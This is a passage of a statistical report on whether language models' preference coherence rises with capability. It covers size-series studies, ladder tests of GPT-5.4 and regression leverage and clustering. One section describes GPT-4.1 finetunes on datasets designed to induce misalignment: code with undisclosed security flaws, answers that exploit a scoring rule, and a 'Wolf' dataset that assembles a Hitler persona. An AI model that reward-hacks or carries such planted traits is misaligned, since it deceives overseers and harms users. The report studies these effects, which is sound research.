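Hägele and colleagues tested models of different sizes from three families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, on MMLU and GPQA. They grouped the questions by how long a reference model, Qwen3 32B, reasoned about them, because models were less accurate on questions that took longer. On the easy MMLU questions, error-incoherence was lower in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest MMLU questions, it rose with size in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise with size in all three families.

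Error-incoherence can rise with model size even when larger models' answers scatter less. In Qwen3, bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group of questions. Variance also fell, but more slowly on the harder questions, so its share of the error grew as the total error shrank.

The way the researchers sorted the questions may exaggerate the rise in Qwen3. They picked out the questions on which Qwen3 32B, one of the larger models in the series, reasoned longest. But they also found that a model's answers vary much more when it happens to reason for longer than usual on a question, so this method could partly select questions on which the answers of Qwen3 32B in particular vary. Reasoning lengths correlate across the Qwen3 sizes, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Gemma 3 and Llama 3, the researchers replaced unusable answers with equal probabilities for all options,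 which affects both the bias and the variance.

For their cleanest size series, they trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. All the models learned from the same data, so size was the only intended difference. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they got better at identifying the right target faster than they got better at reaching it reliably. This is good evidence about that task, but a model's preferences, unlike the task, have no known target.

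### The objection and the revised paper

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that the results mostly point the other way. As the Gemma 3 models grow from 1 to 27 billion parameters, their error-incoherence falls in four of the five groups of questions and rises only slightly in the hardest. He thinks the upward slopes in Qwen3 look like noise. The Gemma 3 series has only four models, so a slight slope in one group is weak evidence in either direction.

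He also objects to the name. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent although it almost never makes a mistake, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. He thinks readers will take "incoherent" in its everyday sense and draw conclusions about future AI that the measure can't support.

In a reply, one of the paper's authors agreed with parts of this and promised a revision. The author wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

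The paper and the blog post have both changed since. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence" rather than the name suggested in the reply. Its abstract still describes the effect of size as "experiment dependent" and keeps the claim that larger models are more incoherent in several settings. A heading in the current blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes an "inconsistent relationship" between model intelligence and error-incoherence. They call the increase in error-incoherence with longer reasoning their most robust finding, and RobertM accepts that they could have reported such a result honestly. But that finding concerns how long a model works on a task, so it doesn't show how size affects coherence.

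### Other measures of the same answers

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave the conclusion open because a hypothesis that has nothing to do with the tested models could explain the results equally well. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, identify a specific problem of this kind, in the formula itself. When each sample is a single letter, as in the three size series, error-incoherence over a set of questions is approximately

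Σ(1 − p_m) / Σ(1 − p_c)

where p_m is the share of samples that give the model's most common answer to a question, p_c is the share that give the correct answer, and the sums run over all questions. The top of the fraction counts departures from the model's usual answer, and the bottom counts wrong answers. If a model becomes more accurate, the bottom shrinks, and the ratio can rise even though the model departs from its usual answer less often.

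In a hypothetical example with two models, each model's usual answer is correct on some questions, and the model never answers the rest correctly.

| Invented model | Questions where its usual answer is correct | Answers that depart from the usual one | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 20% | 33% |
| Strong | 90% | 10% | 53% |

The strong model is more accurate and wavers half as often, but its error-incoherence is higher.

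Graham and colleagues then reanalysed the original data with four other measures: the entropy of each model's answers (how spread out they are), how often two samples for the same question disagreed, how often a sample departed from the model's usual answer, and how often the model got a question wrong that it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, the largest model in each family (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3) had lower values on all four measures than the smallest. The same was true on the hardest fifth of GPQA and on GPQA as a whole.

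This agrees with the trend across models better than the original analysis does. If larger models in a family also waver less on preference questions, they should have fewer cycles in their preferences.

But exam questions have correct answers, and a model that knows the answer will give it every time, so some of the added consistency comes from added knowledge. Such knowledge can't settle whether a model prefers a kayak to $10, so that choice may remain unstable even if the model's exam answers are stable. The comparison also covers only the smallest and largest model in each family, so it doesn't show what happens at sizes in between.

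### Scale and reasoning in GPT-5.4

Ajayi and colleagues tested preferences directly with a ladder test, in which a model chooses between a fixed statement and better or worse versions of an outcome. A model passes if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. The average pass rate was 59.5% across nine model variants without reasoning and seven with it. Most of these variants differ in developer as well as size, but they include three sizes of GPT-5.4, each tested with reasoning off and on.

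The table also shows how often each model picked the better version when it compared two versions from the same ladder directly.

| GPT-5.4 model | Pass rate, reasoning off | Pass rate, reasoning on | Better version picked, off | Better version picked, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% | 98.5% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

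Reasoning raised the pass rate by 23 percentage points on average. Going from the smallest to the largest model raised it by 16 points without reasoning and by 0.4 points with it, an average of 8 (this report's own calculations). Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. They also conclude that coherence does not increase with scale within the family, because Mini scores higher than Standard both with and without reasoning.

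The conclusion about reasoning is better supported, since reasoning helped at all three sizes. The conclusion about scale rests on three models. If they are treated as equally spaced in capability, the slope of a fitted line depends only on Nano and Standard, and it is upward without reasoning and almost flat with reasoning. A regression could therefore show rising coherence in the same numbers that Ajayi and colleagues interpret as evidence against such a rise.

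The direct-comparison results rise with size in both settings, consistent with the trend across models, but the differences are small because all three models are close to 100%. A third measure, the share of ladder comparisons with a statistically significant trend, moves in the opposite direction, falling from 86.1% in Nano to 77.2% in Standard without reasoning and from 76.8% to 66.3% with reasoning. Because the three measures each give a different answer about scale, a claim that coherence rises or falls within this family means little unless it names the measure.

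It's also unclear whether the GPT-5.4 models are a true size series. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation might make a small model's values more coherent than those of the model it learned from. That would explain why Mini does better than Standard, but they didn't test this idea, and it doesn't explain why Nano does worst when reasoning is off.

Their data also include one comparison of training stages. The base version of GLM-4.5, which had only been pretrained, passed 10.1% of the time, and the version with chat training passed 79.5% of the time with reasoning off. This 69-point gap is far larger than any effect of size in GPT-5.4, but some of it may come from the measurement. Ajayi and colleagues scored the base model from the probabilities it gave each answer, and scored the chat model by comparing its repeated answers at temperature 0. The base model can fail because of tiny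 differences in probability, since any dip counts as a failure, while the chat model's repeated answers are often identical, and ties pass.

### When a better option loses

Graham and colleagues cite this experiment for the finding that models at every capability level often fail to prefer improved options. If a model picks A over B, it should also pick A+, a better version of A, over B. Otherwise it prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+, which is a cycle. The test goes back to the philosopher Caspar Hare. Ajayi and colleagues cite his 2010 paper *Take the Sugar* for the principle.

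The direct comparisons in the table show that models recognise the better version. Across the 15 variants with a published figure, they picked it 90.8% to 99.4% of the time. The failures appear when a model instead compares each version with an unrelated statement.

Most of these failures need not be cycles. Suppose a model picks A over B in 90% of its answers, but picks A+, the improved version of A, over B in only 85% (invented numbers). It fails the test because the better version won less often, but it still prefers both versions to B, so its majority choices contain no cycle. A pass also requires all six steps to go the right way. If each step had the same, independent chance of going the right way, a pass rate of 58.6% would correspond to 91% per step, and Nano's 25.3% would correspond to 80% (this report's calculation). The phrase "often fail" is therefore accurate for whole ladders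 but too strong for single improvements.

Another analysis by Ajayi and colleagues measures something closer to utility model accuracy. They fitted a simple statistical model to 80% of the comparisons in each ladder, then used it to predict the rest from the position on the ladder and the identity of the fixed statement. On average, it ranked comparisons where the ladder version was chosen above those where it wasn't 92% of the time, compared with 66% after they shuffled the positions. The language models' choices therefore have a predictable structure, as Mazeika and colleagues found, even where the pass rate is low. The base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest pass rate, but using the position on the ladder significantly improved predictions of its choices in 99% of ladders.

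Pass rates also varied by topic. With reasoning on, they averaged 89% for outcomes about life and species and 39% for outcomes about personal freedom. These averages cover only four and three ladders, respectively, but the 50-point gap is larger than the gap between any two sizes of GPT-5.4. The same models could easily get different pass rates in a study with a different mix of topics.

### Changing the training of one model

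Graham and colleagues varied a model's training but not its size, making 13 finetunes of GPT-4.1 on narrow datasets. Other researchers had designed many of these datasets to produce misaligned behaviour. One contains code with undisclosed security flaws, another contains answers that exploit a scoring rule instead of doing the task, and a third, called Wolf, consists of harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Others contain economics answers with a left-wing or right-wing slant.

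To measure coherence, they asked each model 175 open questions, 20 times each. They chose questions that are short and clear and have either high stakes or an obvious good answer, such as whether someone who has had four beers should drive home. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the 20 answers into groups that contradict each other. The score is the entropy

H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If 15 answers take one position and five take another, H is 0.56 (this report's own example). Raising e to the power of H gives the effective number of positions, here 1.75.

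They avoided forced choices because a model with no preference must still name an option, so its answers will vary for reasons other than incoherence. As an example, they cite *Randomness, not representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which revisited choices between saving people from different countries. When the researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This supports the view that some of the variation in forced choices reflects indifference, which is also how Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias.

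The 16 standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic contradicted themselves very little, with an average H of 0.06, or 1.06 effective positions. Narrow finetuning raised H by between 0.10 and 0.85. For example, the model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when the researchers asked it 20 times who it was.

To check capability, Graham and colleagues tested the finetunes on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. GPT-4.1 scored 94%. Ten of the 13 finetunes stayed within one point of that, but the models trained on insecure code and on reward hacks fell to 78% and 74%. These two were also the least coherent, so their results may partly reflect damaged capability. The researchers then retrained three of the models on versions of the data with longer, reasoned answers, and entropy fell in all three.

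| Training data | GSM8K, original version | GSM8K, version with reasoning | Fall in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 78% | 93% | 0.27 |
| Wolf | 95% | 95% | 0.16 |
| Reward hacks | 74% | 85% | 0.33 |

Wolf is the cleanest comparison, because its answers became more consistent while its accuracy did not change. The insecure-code model's H fell from 0.89 to about 0.62, still roughly ten times the average of the standard models, although the model was nearly as good at maths as GPT-4.1 (this report's own calculation). Later training can therefore change consistency a lot while barely changing a capability score. However, GSM8K is easy for models this strong, and a harder test might have revealed losses in the other finetunes.

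This measure is closer to preference coherence than error-incoherence is, since it doesn't divide by the model's errors. But a model could keep a consistent position on every question and still have cyclic preferences between outcomes. Graham and colleagues did not ask their finetunes to make pairwise choices, so nobody knows whether the contradictions come with more cyclic preferences.

The experiment makes it more plausible that training recipes affect coherence separately from capability, which could give models from one family correlated errors in a regression across developers. Mixing an equal number of ordinary examples into the economics data brought coherence back to the base model's level, which suggests that the breadth of the training data matters. Commercial developers train on much broader data than any of these finetunes, and the 16 standard models all scored well. Differences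 between commercial developers may therefore be much smaller than among the finetunes, but the 16 models come from only two developers, which is too few to estimate how small.

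## How one model or one family can decide the trend

In a least-squares regression, models with capability scores near the average barely affect the slope, while a model far above or below the rest can determine it almost alone. This can happen even if none of the models are related, and related models make it harder to notice.

### Leverage and influence

The leverage of model i is

h_i = 1/n + (x_i − x̄)² / S_xx

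where n is the number of models, x̄ the average capability score, and S_xx the sum of all models' squared distances from that average. If the model's coherence score were one point higher, the fitted line would be h_i points higher at its position. In a straight-line fit the leverages add up to 2, so their average is 2/n. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, recommend a closer look at any point with more than twice the average. Penn State's *Influential Points*, a lesson from a statistics course, also gives a looser cut-off of three times the average.

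Leverage depends only on the capability scores, so it measures how far a model could move the regression line. Influence measures how far the model actually moves the line, and it also depends on the model's coherence score. Penn State illustrates the difference by fitting a line with a slope of 5.12 to 20 points, then adding each of three versions of a 21st point.

| Added point | Slope with the added point |
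|---|---|
| Middle of the range, far from the line | 5.04 |
| Far outside the range, close to the line | 4.93 |
| Far outside the range, far from the line | 3.32 |

Cook's distance combines the two ingredients in one number:

D_i = (s_i² / 2) · h_i / (1 − h_i)

Here s_i is the model's residual divided by its estimated standard deviation, and the 2 is the number of coefficients in a straight line. D_i summarises how far the whole line moves when the model is left out. According to Chen's *Leverage and Influence*, statisticians usually consider a point influential if D_i is above 1.

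These cut-offs are only rough guides. Hoaglin and Welsch regressed the strength of ten wooden beams on two predictors. The beam with the highest leverage (0.60) had an unremarkable residual, and the beam with the most unusual residual had a leverage of 0.42, well below the warning level. Leaving out either beam changed the coefficients by roughly 1 to 1.5 standard errors.

### An invented frontier model

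Suppose eleven models have capability scores of 45, 46 and so on up to 55. Their coherence scores average 70 and show no trend, and their squared distances from 70 add up to 275. A twelfth model, a frontier model, scores 80 on capability and 90 on coherence.

The average capability score of all twelve models is 52.5 and the sum of squared deviations from it, S_xx, is 935, so the frontier model's leverage is 1/12 + 27.5²/935 = 0.89. The fitted slope is 0.59 with the frontier model and zero without it. With all twelve models, the correlation is 0.71 and the usual test gives a p-value of about 0.01.

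The residuals would not reveal this. The frontier model is only 2.2 points above the fitted line, because a point with such high leverage pulls the line towards itself. It is 20 points above the line fitted to the other eleven models. Its Cook's distance is 5.6, far above the usual guideline.

If a second frontier model from the same developer is added, also with a capability score of 80 and a coherence score of 90, each of the two has a leverage of 0.47 and a Cook's distance of only 0.04. Leaving out both models lowers the slope from 0.62 to zero, but leaving out either one lowers it only to 0.59, so the trend looks stable when models are dropped one at a time.

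Deleting one model at a time fails here because the fitted line barely moves while the other frontier model remains. Lecture notes from Dalhousie University state that when r points have the same predictor values, none of them can have a leverage above 1/r. A group of influential points can therefore escape detection even though each would stand out if the others were absent. Models from one developer are likely to form such groups, since they may have similar capability scores and share whatever makes their coherence unusual.

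### Leverage among the 20 models

The invented sample is extreme. Wang and colleagues publish the Intelligence Index scores of their 20 models, and leverage can be calculated from those scores alone. The average score is 34.65 and S_xx is 4,255. The leverages below were calculated for this report.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.15 |
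| DeepSeek V3 | 16 | 0.13 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5 27B | 37 | 0.05 each |
| Opus 4.6 | 53 | 0.13 |
| GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 0.17 each |

The average leverage is 0.10, and no model reaches the warning level of 0.20. The weakest model has as much leverage as either of the two strongest, so an error in measuring a small Llama model would distort the slope as much as an equal error for GPT 5.4.

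The reported correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of cycle probability on Quora questions also limits how much a deletion can matter. It fixes the total scatter around the line, and a deleted model cannot account for more than all of it. The largest share of the slope that a deletion could remove is therefore

√(S_xx / S′_xx − 1) · √(1 − r²) / |r|

where S′_xx is the sum of squares recalculated for the remaining models. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has the highest leverage, this is 42% (this report's own calculation). No single model can be responsible for the whole trend on Quora questions.

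The same check isn't possible for the 2025 study, because its published ranking of 21 models by MMLU accuracy doesn't show how far apart their scores are.

### Leaving out one developer at a time

The leave-one-family-out method refits the line with each family removed in turn. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, recommend such refits for any data that come in groups, along with a version of leverage for whole groups. The partial leverage of family f is its share of S_xx:

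L_f = Σ (x_i − x̄)² / S_xx

with the sum running over the models of that family. These shares add up to 1, so with ten developers the average is 10%.

Wang and colleagues report no such refits for coherence, so this report again uses the size of each model's position bias as a rough substitute for its cycle probability. The table shows how the slope of this bias, in Elo points per point on the Intelligence Index, changes when each developer's models are left out. All figures are this report's own calculations.

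| Developer left out | Models | Partial leverage | Slope, Quora | Slope, GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | −3.6 | −8.6 |
| Meta | 2 | 22% | −3.1 | −4.9 |
| Google | 3 | 19% | −3.3 | −9.0 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 18% | −3.5 | −8.2 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 16% | −5.0 | −9.6 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 10% | −2.9 | −11.3 |
| Any one of the other five | 1 | up to 6% | −3.5 to −4.0 | −7.4 to −9.1 |

Meta contributes only two models but has the highest partial leverage, because both are at the low end of the capability range. The slope stays negative in every refit, but removing Meta makes the GDPval slope 43% less steep and raises its p-value from 0.03 to 0.19.

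Deleting one model at a time can also mislead in real data, as the two Llama models show on GDPval. Leaving out Llama 3.1 8B alone makes the slope slightly steeper, at −8.7, which suggests that this model doesn't contribute to the trend. Leaving out Llama 3.3 70B alone flattens the slope to −5.5, and leaving out both flattens it further, to −4.9, so the smaller model does contribute once the larger one is removed. Llama 3.3 70B's Cook's distance is 0.55, below the guideline of 1, even though removing the model reduces the slope by more than a third.

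Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B have opposite effects on the Quora slope, which is −2.2 without the 70B model, −4.7 without the 8B model, and −3.1 without either. Removing a whole family can therefore change the slope less than removing one of its members if the members fall on opposite sides of the regression line.

For cycle probability itself, the limit on how much deletions can reduce the slope also applies to removing whole developers. On Quora questions, removing Meta could reduce the slope by at most 63%, and removing any other developer by at most 55%, so the trend would keep its direction whichever developer was removed. The actual changes are probably much smaller, since reaching the limit would require the removed developer's models to account for all the scatter around the line. Only the released responses can show how large the changes are and whether the slope would remain statistically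 significant.

Groups of models other than families can also decide the trend. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) reports that removing less than 1% of the data reversed some results of high-profile economics studies, even where standard errors were small. In a sample of 20 models, one model is 5% of the data. Researchers could refit the line without each of the 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, so they wouldn't need the search methods that *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) compares. But such a search selects the group whose removal most weakens the result, so some group will always look influential. The results of removing whole families are easier to interpret because researchers can define the families before they look at any coherence scores.

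### What a stable slope shows

If the slope barely changes in any refit, no single family is responsible for it. But the range of the refitted slopes is not a confidence interval. Any two refits share most of their models, so their slopes differ much less than slopes from new samples would.

MacKinnon and colleagues describe the cluster jackknife, a method that turns the refits into a standard error. One version squares the difference between each refitted slope and the full-data slope, sums the squares, multiplies by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of families, and takes the square root. For position bias on GDPval, this gives a standard error of 4.7 and a 95% interval from −19.1 to 2.0 (this report's own calculation). The interval includes zero even though all ten refitted slopes are negative.

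Removing one family at a time also can't reveal a bias that all families share. Suppose every developer trains its more capable models harder to follow answer formats, and this alone adds 0.2 coherence points per point of capability. The slope would then be 0.2 too high in every refit, whichever family is removed. Reasoning could have a similar effect in the sample of Wang and colleagues. Eight of the eleven models with scores of 37 or more reasoned before answering, compared with three of the nine below 37. Those eight models come from six developers, so removing any one developer leaves most of the imbalance.

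A large change in slope also has more than one possible explanation. The slope on GDPval may flatten without Meta because Meta's training produces unusual position bias, or because position bias falls steeply with capability among weak models from all developers and then levels off. Deleting the two Llama models can't separate these explanations, because it removes both a developer and the bottom of the capability range. Separating them would require weak models from other developers.

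### Keeping the frontier model

A researcher might object that the frontier model is the most informative point in the sample, so dropping it discards the best evidence. Hoaglin and Welsch likewise note that extreme points usually provide the most information about a regression line's slope, and that omitting them can greatly reduce the slope's precision. They also warn against discarding points automatically.

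The invented example supports this objection. With the frontier model, the 95% confidence interval for the slope is 0.18 to 1.00. Without it, the interval is −1.19 to 1.19, so the other eleven models are compatible with no trend and also with a slope of 0.59. Their capability scores span only ten points, too narrow a range to estimate the slope precisely. Deleting the frontier model therefore shows that nearly all the evidence for the trend comes from that model, but it doesn't refute the trend.

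That evidence is weaker than the narrower interval suggests. The frontier model's developer or training recipe might explain its high coherence, and with no other model near a score of 80, the regression can't separate these explanations from capability. The interval also depends on the trend being a straight line between 55 and 80, where the sample has no models.

Penn State recommends analysing the data with and without the influential point and reporting both results if they differ substantially. For the invented sample, a researcher would report a slope of 0.59 with the frontier model and zero without it, and give the interval for each. Reporting both is honest, but it doesn't settle whether preference coherence rises with capability.

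More models in the gap below the frontier model could help show whether the trend depends on it. Suppose the researcher adds four models with capability scores of 60, 65, 70 and 75, which lowers the frontier model's leverage from 0.89 to 0.39. If their coherence scores rise evenly from 70 towards 90, the slope is 0.62 with the frontier model and 0.60 without it, so the trend no longer depends on that model. If all four have a coherence score of 70, the slope is 0.27 with the frontier model and zero without it, and the frontier model looks like an exception. The four models should come from different developers, because related models could shift the line as a group.

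Wang and colleagues' sample also has a gap in capability scores, with nine models from 12 to 27, eleven from 37 to 57, and none in between. By this report's calculation, the difference between the two groups' averages accounts for 83% of the variation in capability, so the fitted line mostly reflects the difference between them. Testing models with scores around 32, both with and without reasoning, would show whether cycles decrease steadily across the range or drop between the two groups.

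## How relatedness changes the precision of the slope

Related models can make the slope's usual confidence interval too narrow, and how much depends on where the models sit on the capability axis. Refitting the line without one developer shows whether the trend depends on that developer's models, but not how wide the interval should be.

### The interval for independent models

For the correlation of 0.756 that Mazeika and colleagues reported, the usual interval takes three steps, described in OnlineStatBook's *Correlation*, part of an online textbook. The numbers here are this report's own calculation and assume 23 models. The first step is Fisher's transformation, which converts the correlation r into a quantity z:

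z = ½ · ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) ) = ½ · ln(1.756 / 0.244) = 0.987

This helps because r cannot exceed 1, so estimates of a high correlation scatter further below the true value than above it. Estimates of z scatter almost symmetrically, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For 23 models that is 1/√20, or 0.224, and the 95% interval for z is

0.987 ± 1.96 × 0.224 = 0.549 to 1.425

The last step converts both ends of the interval back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1), which gives 0.50 to 0.89. The interval extends 0.26 below the estimate but only 0.13 above it. SAS (2017), the statistics software company, attributes this kind of asymmetry to the nonlinear conversion back to r.

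The number of models affects this calculation only through n − 3. If the 23 models carry as much information as ten unrelated ones, the interval becomes 0.24 to 0.94.

### How shared errors tilt the line

The fitted slope b̂ differs from the true slope b by a weighted sum of the models' errors:

b̂ − b = Σ (x_i − x̄)·e_i / S_xx

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for every pair of terms. With independent errors the covariances are zero, and the slope has variance σ²/S_xx, where σ² is the variance of one error. If the errors of relatives correlate at ρ_e, every pair of models i and j in the same family also contributes a term proportional to

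(x_i − x̄)·(x_j − x̄)·ρ_e·σ²

The sign of this term depends on the two capability scores. Suppose a developer's training raises the coherence of two of its models by 3 points each (invented numbers). If both models are 10 points above the average capability, each adds 30 to the weighted sum, and the slope increases. If one is 10 points above the average and the other 10 below, their contributions of +30 and −30 cancel, so the shared error raises the whole line without changing its slope.

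Adding up all the pairs gives the Moulton formula, named after the economist Brent Moulton. It states how many times larger the slope's variance is than it would be with independent errors:

1 + [ V(m)/m̄ + m̄ − 1 ] · ρ_x · ρ_e

Here m is the number of models in a family, and m̄ and V(m) are the mean and variance of m across families. The intraclass correlation of capability, ρ_x, is 1 if all members of a family have the same score and close to 0 if they are no more alike than models in general. The term in square brackets is the number of relatives the average model has in the sample. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, call the formula a useful approximation and credit the version for unequal group sizes to Moulton.

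The formula gives the right answer for the earlier invented example in which a researcher entered ten unrelated models twice. Each entry has one "relative", its duplicate, and both correlations are 1. The variance therefore doubles, and the 20 entries estimate the slope only as precisely as the ten models would.

Moulton's *Random group effects and the precision of regression estimates* (1986) examined several economic datasets and concluded that the assumption of independent errors is usually wrong and often makes standard errors far too small. Even a weak correlation can have this effect. Cameron and Miller describe a later example of his, a regression of earnings on characteristics of US states, with 18,946 people in 49 states. The errors of people in the same state had a correlation of only 0.032, but each person shared a state with about 386 others, so the correct standard errors were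 3.7 times the usual ones. Models in language-model samples have far fewer relatives, so a correlation this weak would hardly matter there.

### The effective sample size of 21 models

The effective sample size is the number of independent models that would give the same precision as the related ones. It equals the number of models divided by the variance multiplier.

The best-known version of this correction is for an average rather than a slope. Lynn and Gabler trace it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who in 1965 gave the multiplier as 1 + (b − 1)·ρ for groups of b observations. Capability doesn't appear in the formula because every observation counts positively towards an average, so shared errors never cancel. In an invented example with five families of four models and ρ = 0.5, the multiplier is 2.5, so the 20 models estimate the average only as precisely as eight unrelated models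 would. Doubling each family to eight models raises this equivalent number to only 8.9, and adding more models to the same families can't raise it above ten. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish’s formula for design effects*, derive a version of the formula that also covers weighting, and interpret its result as a conservative value.

The effect of relatedness on the slope's precision depends on ρ_x. If each developer counts as one family, the 21 models in the 2025 study's similarity figure come from families of 8, 7, 3 and 3, and the average model has 5.24 relatives. The next table assumes ρ_e = 0.5 because no study has reported ρ_e for preference coherence. All the numbers are this report's own calculations.

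| ρ_x | Variance multiplier | Increase in standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 21 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 12% | 17 |
| 0.8 | 3.10 | 76% | 7 |
| 1 | 3.62 | 90% | 6 |

A weaker correlation between errors would do less damage. With ρ_e = 0.1, the increase for ρ_x = 0.8 drops from 76% to 19%.

In the extreme case of ρ_x = 1, entering n = 6 into Fisher's formula gives an interval of −0.14 to 0.97 for r = 0.756, which includes zero. Keeping n = 21 and multiplying the standard error of z by 1.90 gives 0.11 to 0.95, which excludes zero. The methods disagree because Fisher's formula subtracts 3 from n, which matters much more for six models than for 21. With so little information, the choice of approximation can determine whether a result looks significant.

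For a slope estimated from families of equal size, the effective sample size equals the number of families only if ρ_x and ρ_e are both 1, meaning that relatives have identical capability scores and identical errors. This is the worst case as long as errors are equally correlated within families and all families share one slope. Size series largely avoid it because the models in each family differ in capability.

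Most of the variation in capability rank among the 21 models lies within developers. Two models from the same developer are on average slightly further apart in rank than two models picked at random, and ρ_x is −0.12. Shared errors therefore cancel more often than they add up. The table shows the result for three ways of drawing families, again with ρ_e = 0.5 and ranks in place of the unpublished scores.

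| Rule for drawing families | Variance multiplier | Change in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 0.68 | −18% |
| Same main generation | 0.85 | −8% |
| Same version number | 1.07 | +3% |

The gain under the developer rule is smaller in practice because the formula treats σ² as known, while a researcher has to estimate it from the residuals. Related errors partly shift the whole line instead of scattering points around it, so the residuals in this sample would understate σ² by about 12%. The true standard error would then be 12% smaller than the reported one, rather than 18%.

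When the 20 models of Wang and colleagues are grouped by developer, the same assumption increases the standard error by less than 5% (this report's own calculation). Differences between developers could bias the slope much more in that sample, but the Moulton formula covers only imprecision. It assumes that a family's shared error is unrelated to its capability. If that assumption is wrong, the slope is biased, and widening the interval doesn't correct it.

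### Close relatives with similar scores

The formula also assumes that errors are equally correlated for every pair of models within a family. Montes-Rojas (2016), in *An equicorrelation Moulton factor in the presence of arbitrary intra-cluster correlation*, shows that the formula understates the variance when the pairs with the most strongly correlated errors also tend to have similar values on the horizontal axis. This pattern is plausible for language models. For example, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are probably more closely related to each other than either is to Llama 2 7B, and their MMLU scores are also more similar.

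In an invented sample, each family has models of four sizes, with capability scores 15 and 5 points below the average and 5 and 15 points above it. Errors correlate at 0.5 between neighbouring sizes and not at all between the others, so the average correlation within a family is 0.25. If every pair within a family had that average correlation, the slope's variance would be 25% lower than with independent errors. It is instead 25% higher, because the two neighbouring pairs on the same side of the average add more variance than the neighbouring pair on opposite sides removes.

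A size series can therefore lose its advantage if only neighbouring sizes have similar errors. The estimates for the 21 models above leave out this effect because nobody has measured which pairs of models have the most similar errors.

Choosing the groups also takes judgement. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, point out that the standard theory doesn't explain why researchers adjust for some groupings, such as US states, and not for others, such as gender. For language models, a researcher could group by developer, by base model, or by whether the model reasons before answering. Grouping by developer makes sense because the tested developers are a sample from a larger set. A plot usually includes models both with and without reasoning, so it is better to account for reasoning with a separate term in the regression.

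### Pseudoreplication

In ecology, treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for a treatment effect when the treatments have no replicates or the replicates are not independent. A typical case would be fertilising one field, leaving another alone, and comparing 50 plants from each. The 100 plants give a precise estimate of the difference between the fields, but soil could explain that difference just as well as fertiliser. Hurlbert found pseudoreplication in 27% of 176 published experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

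The equivalent for language models would be a plot with ten weak models from one developer and ten strong models from another. The regression could not separate the effect of capability from the effect of developer. If each developer's models also shared the same error, the plot would contain only two independent points, which a line always fits perfectly. The published samples are much better because the larger developers supply both weaker and stronger models.

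In *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, Schank argues that worries about dependent samples, and about experiments that sample too narrowly for the hypotheses they test, come from misunderstandings of statistical inference, including the role of randomisation. But randomisation can't help much here because nobody randomly assigned capability levels to developers. The worry about narrow sampling also applies directly to a claim about language models in general that rests on a few developers.

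### Slopes that differ between families

The discussion so far assumes that every family has the same true slope. If coherence instead rises steeply with capability under one developer's training recipe and barely at all under another's, the estimated slope has a further source of uncertainty that adding models from the same families can't remove.

Let the true slopes of different families vary around an average with standard deviation τ, and let s² be the variance with which the study measures one family's slope. The average slope of G equally weighted families then has variance

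(τ² + s²) / G

Testing more sizes in each family reduces s² but leaves τ² unchanged, so the variance can't fall below τ²/G. In the next table, τ is 0.3 and s is 0.4 with four sizes per family. With 16 sizes over the same range, s falls to 0.2. All the numbers are invented.

| Families | Sizes per family | Models | Standard error of the average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 0.180 |
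| 4 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.150 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 | 0.125 |

Sixteen families with four sizes each give a more precise estimate of the slope than any number of models from four families. A regression that assumed a common slope would give a standard error of 0.100 for the second row, little more than half the correct value. Adding family fixed effects doesn't correct the standard error, because the regression still assumes a common slope.

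*The Effects of Misspecifying the Random Part of Multilevel Models* makes the same point about grouped data in general: standard errors are too small when a researcher treats a slope as fixed but it varies between groups. It adds that tests for varying slopes can miss real variation, which leads researchers to fix the slope by mistake. A non-significant test in a sample of four families is therefore weak evidence that they share a slope.

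The limit of τ²/G applies only to predictions about other families. Researchers can measure the average slope of the four tested families as precisely as they like by testing more model sizes in each family.

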